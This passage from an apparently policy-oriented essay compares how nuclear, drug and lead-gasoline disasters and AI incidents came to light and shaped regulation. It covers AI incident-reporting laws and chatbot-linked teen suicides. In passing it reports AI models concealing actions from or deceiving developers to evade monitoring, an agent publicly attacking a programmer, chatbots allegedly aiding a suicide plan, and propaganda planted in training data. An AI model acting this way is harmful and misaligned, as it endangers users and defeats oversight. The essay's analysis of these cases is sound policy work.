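On 16 July 1979, less than four months after the accident, a dam failed at United Nuclear Corporation's uranium mill near Church Rock, New Mexico. The dam held back a pond of tailings, the acidic and radioactive waste left after uranium is extracted from ore. Millard, Gallaher and colleagues (1983), in *The Church Rock Uranium Mill Tailings Spill*, reported for the state that 94 million gallons of liquid and 1,100 tons of solids escaped, the largest release of liquid radioactive waste on record in the United States. A small emergency dam caught most of the solids. Most of the liquid ran down the Puerco River, through Gallup and into Arizona, and dried up about 100 river miles from the mill. It crossed a mix of Navajo, private and government land where most rural families grazed sheep, goats and cattle.

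Writers often say, as Environment & Society Portal's *The Church Rock Uranium Mill Spill* does, that Church Rock released more radiation than Three Mile Island, but this is true only if the noble gases from the reactor are left out. The spill carried about 46 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of alpha-emitting material, while roughly 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island. The reactor also vented millions of curies of noble gases, mainly xenon, which disperse quickly and which the body hardly absorbs.

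Few people outside the region heard about the Church Rock spill. *The Sequoyah Corporation fuels release and the Church Rock spill* (Brugge, DeLemos and Bui, 2007) contrasts the "highly visible end" of the nuclear industry with its early steps, the mining and milling of ore, whose health effects people may appreciate less. According to Wikipedia's *Church Rock uranium mill spill*, scholars also see class and racism as reasons for the neglect, since most of the people affected were poor Native Americans. New Mexico's governor refused the Navajo Nation's request to have the site declared a federal disaster area, which limited the aid available to residents.

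Officials could see the spill, but that did not make it visible to the public. The state began monitoring the river within hours and ordered the company to stop discharging waste into the pond, which closed the mill for about three months. Nine public agencies and laboratories joined the monitoring, and Congress held a hearing that October.

Millard and colleagues concluded that the spill had little or no effect on health, although some of their evidence was thin. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) chose the six Navajo people most likely to have been exposed, and tests found normal levels of radioactive material in their bodies. Livestock along the river carried more radioactivity than animals elsewhere, but the CDC suspected a different source. Uranium mines upstream had been pumping contaminated water into the Puerco every day since 1968. This had attracted even less notice than the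 spill, but Millard and colleagues thought it might be a greater long-term hazard. In *Uranium Spill Still Worries Navajos* (Social History for Every Classroom, 1983), Navajos said they still could not return to normal lives of farming and herding.

The comparison shows that an accident can become a national warning even if it injures few people or none. It doesn't isolate the effect of visibility, because Three Mile Island also had days of suspense about whether the reactor would explode, while Church Rock could pass for an ordinary dam failure.

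### How the Kemeny Commission divided the blame

The operators' mistakes received more scrutiny than they might have otherwise because so many people were watching. According to Time's *Human error is to blame*, investigators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, found that the operators had turned a minor glitch into a potential disaster by worrying about overfilling the reactor and refusing to believe instruments that showed the core overheating.

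President Carter had meanwhile appointed a separate commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, quoted in *Physics Today*, the commission found that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor that made the accident serious. But it attributed the operators' actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these problems. The commission thought such problems were bound to lead to an accident like this one eventually.

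One of the earlier incidents supports that view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was made by Babcock & Wilcox, the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. The core survived because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse gave the substitution test a clear result, since a different crew had made the same mistake, but hardly anyone outside the industry and the NRC knew about it.

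After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and set up an office to study operating data from every plant. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of mishaps to the utilities. In his book *Three Mile Island*, NRC historian J. Samuel Walker calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. GAO noted that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies the inquiries found, and had not considered most of them important.

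### Kyshtym and Chernobyl

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret nuclear weapons plant near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals. According to official figures in Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the explosion released 2 million curies and left a radioactive trail 65 miles long, and more than 10,000 people were evacuated. The Soviet government first published these figures in June 1989, nearly 32 years after the explosion. The state news agency said the accident had stayed secret because the plant was military.

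Outsiders had heard of it before then. The exiled Soviet biologist Medvedev disclosed the explosion to Western readers in a *New Scientist* article, *Two decades of dissidence* (1976). Many American experts did not believe him. A report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory described several minor incidents, "embellished by rumor", as more probable (Understanding Society, *Soviet nuclear disasters*, 2019). A CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, described some of his conclusions as "greatly exaggerated". Soviet files that became available after 1991 showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than his critics.

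Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, argues that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960, from informants and aerial photographs, and that the US government kept quiet to protect its own nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, its plutonium site in Washington State. But the CIA memo's writer dismissed most of the intelligence reports as hearsay, so ignorance may account for some of the silence. The public had no way to judge between Medvedev and the experts. The best open evidence came from Soviet papers about plants and fish in contaminated lakes. The papers did not mention an explosion, but Medvedev, and later scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, inferred the accident from them.

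The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986, and the wind carried fallout abroad. On Monday morning, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish stations found the same fallout. Its composition and the wind direction suggested that it came from a damaged reactor in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet Union admitted in a short televised statement that there had been an accident.

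Independent detection reduced the delay from 32 years to less than three days. It allowed other countries to protect people, for example by restricting food or, in Poland, giving iodine to millions of children. In August, Soviet scientists presented a long account of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. In September, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Soviet citizens benefited less. The authorities had begun evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant, before the Swedish alarm, but they still held the May Day parade in Kiev.

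The Swedish measurements also revealed little about why the reactor had exploded. The account presented in Vienna put most of the blame on the operators, and international experts largely accepted it until 1992, when they gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods, which were supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this effect in tests in 1983. Similarly, millions of people saw the space shuttle Challenger explode in 1986, but they had not seen the engineers' earlier warnings.

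### What only the developer can see

When an AI system fails, most of the evidence is in its developer's logs, which record what users asked, what the model did and what internal tests found. A victim with good records may notice something wrong but may not know whose model was responsible. Even OpenAI did not immediately trace the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to its own models, and a model that conceals its actions can mislead its developer too.

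*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least incentive to report it. Developers often can't see what happens afterward, though. A company may know that a user asked its AI for help with a weapon but never learn whether he built one, and police who find the weapon may not know about the conversation.

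Several public databases are meant to fill the gap, the largest being the AI Incident Database. Because they depend on volunteers and news reports, they are much more likely to include incidents that happen in public, which makes them a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure and have too little support from industry and government. Gomez and colleagues add that relying on English-language media gives the databases a geographic bias.

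Wei and Heim compared nine industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that eight did not rely on independent databases alone. They also found a conflict between learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. American aviation deals with this by having NASA run a confidential reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear it.

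### What the reporting laws require

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers

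- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if this results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

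New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Under California's definition, a model breaking into another company's computers does not count as a loss of control if nobody is injured. Unless the damage is catastrophic, the developer has to report the break-in only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Gomez and colleagues similarly object that a developer knows at once when its model's weights are stolen but may never learn of the deaths that would make the theft reportable. They also point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a separate duty to report near misses. An AI equivalent of the near miss at Davis-Besse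 could therefore also go unreported.

The public may not learn of a failure that is reported to officials. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Secrecy may protect sensitive details and encourage candor, but officials could recognize a warning that nobody else hears about, much as the NRC knew of deficiencies before 1979.

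*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is not a serious threat. The argument might include the claim that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Reporting would therefore depend on whether an event is evidence against claims the developer made in advance. But developers would write the arguments themselves, and few events would count as incidents under a vague one. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss failures during a company's own testing.

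### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to work out which AI incidents governments should handle together. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from other industries, and reduced them to eight questions:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? (The version they tested excludes military uses.)
3. Does it call for immediate escalation, as when a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, or an AI system evades its developer's control?
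4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Could it cause irreversible harm?
8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen in other systems?

The answers lead to escalation, to an alert that shares information or offers support, or to no international action. The team then applied the questions to ten real or alleged incidents.

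| Incident | Outcome | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | The developer, Anthropic |
| Grok users made sexualized images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Images posted on X |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Outside security researchers |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | OpenAI's statistics, lawsuits and clinical reports |
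| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | The agent's public posts |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | No action | Police and intelligence services |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | No action | Press reports |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | No action | OpenAI's internal flags |
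| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors |
| The Pravda network of websites planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | The same kinds of outside investigators |

The questions worked best for sudden events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. They worked badly for the psychological harm and the Grok images, where each case might look minor and the harm was cumulative. Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about the images, writing in one passage that the severity question revealed the problem once they added the images together, and in another that only the problem's spread across borders led to escalation. For continuing harms, they recommend measuring the usual rate and raising the alarm when it climbs, as banks do with fraud.

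Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team accepts that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The test better shows where the evidence was. More access to developers would have helped with several incidents, including the psychological harm, where outsiders had only OpenAI's global total. It would have helped less with Moltbook, because the platform's operator, not a model developer, held the relevant data. In the ricin case, the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. A chatbot's logs might have shown that he asked about poisons, but they would hardly have shown whether the answers made a difference.

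The Russian campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even a complete view across all developers would not have revealed them. Investigators had to find evidence from the outside, as the Swedes did in 1986. The media-rating company NewsGuard tested ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the Pravda network's claims 33% of the time.

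## Identifiable victims: when the people harmed are known

Nobody can name a person whom the Pravda network harmed, which makes the harm easier to ignore, according to an old idea in economics and psychology. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a particular person's death stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of this feeling disappears when the death is only a statistic. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent more than $700,000 to help her. People give far less for each of the thousands of children who die in car accidents every year.

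Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) wrote in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* that this preference for known victims was widely believed to exist, but that nobody had tested its possible causes. One possible cause is that people respond to the share of a group that is harmed, so ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm them more than ten deaths in a country of millions. Jessica was the only child in the well, so saving her meant saving everyone in danger. Another possible cause is that people feel sympathy for a victim with a name and a face that they don't feel for a number.

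### Five dollars for Rokia

The best-known experiments are by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people in a Pennsylvania student center $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, and gave each person a letter saying they could donate any of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. Others had only statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics, a gap of more than three quarters of a standard deviation.

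Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their donations averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the millions. The lesson made them more consistent, but only by reducing what they gave to the girl. In another experiment, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the statistics, and $1.43 when it contained both. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thinking weakens sympathy for a known victim without creating any for the other victims.

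Later research gives little reason to believe that this is generally true. If it were, it would matter a great deal for warning shots, because a campaigner who followed a child's story with figures showing how common the problem was would lose much of the story's effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of just 0.05 between identifying the victim and giving help. This is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the lower end of the margin of error was close to zero. The effect seemed more reliable for a single victim, such as a photographed child in poverty. When the experimenters identified a whole group, people tended to give slightly less than they gave to an anonymous group.

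FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and marks it as failed. They preregistered their study, meaning they set their plan before collecting data. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and at most about 0.3% after allowing for sampling error. They also reanalyzed the pooled experiments, found moderate signs that journals had favored positive results, and estimated the true correlation at 0.002. Another team asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imagined $5 they would give to save one sick child or a group of eight. Including names, ages and pictures made no detectable difference.

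Hypothetical donations are a weaker test than real cash donations, and people who answer online surveys for a living may have become hard to move emotionally. Still, the claim that people give much more to help a known victim than to help victims described by a statistic is no longer reliable.

Most people never hear about most harm, so a named child may also matter because journalists cover her at all. Jessica McClure's rescue, for example, was national news for two days. The experiments could not show how much attention each kind of victim would have attracted, because the researchers gave every participant a letter about hunger to read.

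Even a strong effect on donations might not carry over to regulation. A donor decides in a few minutes what to do with a few dollars, while a legislator decides over months, with lobbyists on both sides, and mostly spends other people's money. Giving to Rokia would also help Rokia herself, whereas a drug law cannot help a child who has already died, only people who have not been identified.

An accident can provoke anger as well as sympathy for the victim. Small and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became angrier at an identifiable wrongdoer than at an unidentified one. That anger could make people less likely to see an accident as a systemic failure, since the person at the controls is usually identifiable too. After the Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the public knew the driver's identity as well as hers.

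### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

In the summer of 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell, but did not test whether it was poisonous, which the law did not require. It sent out 633 shipments in September.

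*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), written for the FDA's magazine, gives the best account of what followed. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory soon isolated the poison. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recovering the drug. With state officials, they got back all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people in 15 states. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, though writers often remember the victims as children.

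One mother wrote to President Roosevelt about the death of her daughter Joan. "All that is left to us is the caring for her little grave," she wrote, and she asked him to stop the sale of such drugs. A. S. Calhoun, a doctor in Mississippi, described his agony at having prescribed the elixir to six patients who died, including his best friend.

Investigators could also trace what had happened to individual victims, which a death rate alone would not have allowed. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died. The inspector asked around town and heard about a lumber mill worker whose symptoms matched the poison. The man's sister said that the family had followed local custom and left his medicine on his grave. She led the inspector a mile and a half into the fields to the grave, where he found a bottle with the doctor's label and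 some elixir still in it. Four of the doctor's patients had in fact died.

It was also hard to blame the doctors who prescribed the elixir. Calhoun had used sulfanilamide safely for years, and many other doctors' patients died the same way after taking the product. Samuel Massengill, who owned the company, denied any responsibility because there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product". The law had left him free to sell an untested poison, so his statement did little to defend his firm but strengthened the case for a new law. The FDA could seize the drug only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no power to recover it.

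Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, argued that the problem was systemic. He reminded the public that people were still dying or going blind from dinitrophenol, a drug another company had put on the market some years earlier, and that manufacturers were bringing out new and relatively untried drugs almost daily.

According to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, a bill had already languished in Congress for five years, even though the agency had taken an exhibit of dangerous but legal products on tour, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa.

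Ballentine reports that supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, so some version of the bill might well have passed a year or two later even without the deaths. Their effect is clearer in the section on new drugs, which Congress added in response to the disaster and which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The deaths therefore changed the content of the law as well as its timing. But without a bill already in progress, Congress probably would not also have reformed the rules for food, cosmetics and medical devices, which had nothing to do with the elixir.

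This evidence comes mainly from the FDA, which gained power from the law and has reason to favor this account. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 act, observes that scholars commonly describe the origins of regulation as a dramatic event, followed by a public outcry and then a statute. The pattern is easy to find in hindsight because few people write histories of tragedies that led to no regulation. Dinitrophenol also had known victims, but Congress had not changed the law.

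### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide is a better test of how much victims matter, because it had thousands of victims abroad and very few in the United States. A German company introduced it as a sedative in 1956, and it was soon on sale in more than 40 countries, where pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought Merrell's evidence read more like testimonials than science. She kept asking for more data, even though the company complained to her superiors.

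Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to phocomelia, a rare condition in which a baby's hands or feet grow directly from the shoulders or hips. The FDA historian John Swann, interviewed in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 birth defect cases. About 17 were in the United States. In roughly seven of these, the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The other ten or so resulted from Merrell's supposed clinical trial, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients.

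Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was trying to pass a drug bill. His hearings opened in 1959 and were about the high price of medicines, but he took up effectiveness as well after a former drug company executive remarked that some advertised products did not work. He introduced the bill in 1961, against fierce opposition from the industry, the American Medical Association and some members of his own party.

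The children born with defects abroad did little to help the bill at first. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a pediatric cardiologist who had seen the defects in Europe, told Congress about them. According to Swann, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, and the coverage more or less ended there. Early that summer, Kefauver's opponents gutted his bill at a meeting he did not know about.

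A few weeks later, one of Kefauver's aides tipped off the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. The first reporter to hear the tip didn't pursue it. The second, Morton Mintz, had never written about medicines, but an editor had chosen him for his "capacity for outrage". Mintz tells the story in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*. His *Post* article appeared on the front page on 15 July 1962, and other papers quickly followed. Congress passed the amendments less than three months later, on 10 October.

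Mintz's story identified a heroine, Kelsey, the stubborn official who had prevented "an appalling American tragedy". For American readers it was a near miss, and the safeguards had largely worked, since thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. But readers could see from the children harmed abroad what Kelsey had prevented, and they soon learned that Merrell had handed out some 2.5 million pills anyway. That August, President Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets.

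Many Americans also knew the name of Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona television presenter who had taken thalidomide while pregnant and was seeking an abortion. Arizona congressman Morris Udall (1962), in *Thalidomide*, a report to his constituents, mentioned her alongside the several hundred malformed babies he believed had been born in Europe, and hoped that these tragedies would lead to better drug laws for everyone.

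The bill already before Congress shaped the new law more in 1962 than in 1938. The 1962 law's main change was to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings and had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. It was still worth having. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 turned out to be ineffective. Other provisions responded more directly to thalidomide. The FDA now had to approve each drug, whereas before it only had to fail to object in time. It also supervised trials more closely, and most patients in trials had to give informed consent.

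Kefauver still lost on prices, his original cause. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition were gone by the time the bill passed. Mintz thinks the industry found these provisions far more repugnant than the safety rules. Seeing deformed children gave people a strong reason to support drug testing, but no reason to support cheaper drugs. Public alarm could save a bill that its opponents had nearly killed, but only the parts that people could connect, however loosely, with what had frightened them.

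In both years the victims made it politically harder for legislators to keep doing nothing, and the bill largely determined what they did. The thalidomide case also counts against a simple version of the identifiable-victim claim, because the injuries to thousands of children were not enough to save Kefauver's bill until somebody found a way to make them news in Washington.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

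The best-known victims of AI failures are young people who died after long conversations with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been using Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, and he had grown attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. She alleged that Character.AI had knowingly built an addictive product for children, that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexual and romantic conversations, and that nobody had stepped in when he wrote about suicide.

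Character.AI expressed sorrow, announced new protections for minors, and argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The company later stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that the chatbot discouraged him from talking to his family and gave him information that helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the release of the model he was using and designed it to keep people engaged.

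OpenAI responded differently in public and in court. When the family sued, the company said it was deeply saddened and acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It added parental controls the following month. In a court filing that November, however, it denied causing the death. It pointed out that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and argued that he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. In making this argument, OpenAI came close to attributing the death to operator error by a 16-year-old user.

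It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a death. Suppose 100 million people use one, and 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide in a year, a rate typical of many countries. Then 10,000 users would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have been talking to it in their last days. So the fact that someone used a chatbot before dying is, on its own, almost no evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

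The conversations are much better evidence. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone. Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs, but a bereaved family can have its own copy and show it to a lawyer, a reporter or a senator. Like the bottle on the grave in South Carolina, the transcripts connect a particular death to a particular product. They do not prove that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, but readers can judge whether it responded as a decent product should. Such evidence may be the most important thing a known victim contributes, and its value doesn't depend on anyone feeling more sympathy for one child than for a thousand.

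No jury decided what had caused Sewell Setzer's death, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. That October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt. Besides facing lawsuits, the company had struggled to earn money. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves the dispute about causes unresolved and doesn't produce the findings that an accident investigator would publish.

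OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits, which vary in how much they attribute to the chatbot. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, describes a parent's complaint that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent a suicide, while CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's allegation that its design led to one. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Its announcement opens by quoting a parent who blamed the loss of a child on OpenAI's freedom to talk to children.

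### A lesson about companions and children

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", roughly those that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line, and must make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had already adopted a narrower law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025.

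Here the victim was known before the bill was introduced, unlike in 1938 and 1962. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it with him. Statistics played little part. OpenAI first published estimates of how many of its users showed signs of a mental-health emergency two weeks after Newsom signed the law. This case is some of the better evidence that known victims can influence regulation, though parents and politicians in California had already been worrying about social media for years.

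The two families' influence had limits. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He objected that it might amount to a ban on minors using such products. The families' stories supported both bills, but the one that became law required much less of the companies.

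Legislators drew a lesson about companion chatbots and minors. In the same session, California passed SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, under which a death like Adam Raine's would not normally count as a critical safety incident. The legislature treated the dangers of advanced AI and the deaths of teenagers as separate subjects, even though OpenAI makes both frontier models and the chatbot Raine used. The attorneys general have also put the deaths in a familiar category. According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the attorneys general's accusations against OpenAI echo those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers and social media.

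A narrow lesson is partly reasonable. Children are easier to manipulate than adults, and a product built to simulate friendship carries risks that a tax calculator does not. A chatbot that was too agreeable to a desperate boy is also little evidence about whether AI systems might seize power. But OpenAI's admission about long conversations matters more widely, because the behavior the company had trained into its model became less reliable as the conversation went on. Developers should at least ask whether the same happens when the model does other long tasks, which neither SB 243 nor the New York law requires.

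Lawyers may extend the lesson to other chatbot harms before legislators do. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in California over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license. Their complaint concerns bad medical advice, which a chatbot could give to a user of any age, whether or not it acts as a companion.

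## Speed: sudden failures compared with slow or repeated ones

Sudden harm gives people a common moment to react to. People hear about it within the same few days, reporters press officials for an explanation, and investigators can compare conditions just before and just after. A death provides such a moment even when the conversations that led up to it went on for months. Harm that builds up over decades doesn't, because each year looks much like the last and people judge what is normal by what they already live with. Leaded gasoline caused both sudden and gradual harm.

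### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from knocking, a combustion fault that limited their power. The leaded fuel went on sale in February 1923, although scientists had already warned about it. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, quote a chemist who told the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about public health, GM's Thomas Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

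The first people to die were seven workers who made the additive at GM's plant in Ohio and DuPont's in southern New Jersey, between September 1923 and the fall of 1924. Nobody outside the companies connected these deaths, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). Then, between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant, across the river from New York City. Another 35 of the 49 people who worked with the additive there became severely ill. Some snatched at imaginary insects, and some were put in straitjackets. The story made front pages around the world.

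The companies blamed the workers. One supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed their carelessness and washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters, though he had recently taken a long vacation to recover from lead poisoning. With four in five of the workers dead or poisoned, it was hard to believe that individual carelessness was the cause. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. When it ended, the Ethyl Corporation, which the manufacturers had set up to sell the additive, suspended production and sales. The accident was sudden, and it led to the suspension of a very profitable product in under seven months.

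The suspension did not last. A committee of seven scientists had until January 1926 to decide whether the fuel endangered the public. It relied on a study of 252 men in two Ohio cities, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded fuel for two years. The committee's report that month, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and asked for public money to keep studying it. The government left that work to the Ethyl Corporation, whose scientists dominated the field for about forty years.

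The Bayway deaths had led officials to ask whether the fuel was dangerous to the public, but their inquiry could detect only harm that appeared fairly quickly. Emery Hayhurst, a public health official who was secretly a consultant for Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the fuel was dangerous. That is a reasonable test for a poison that acts within days. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the damage from lead would instead grow so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awaken to the situation".

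As leaded gasoline spread, its harm became harder to recognize because almost nobody was left unexposed to serve as a comparison. Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background.

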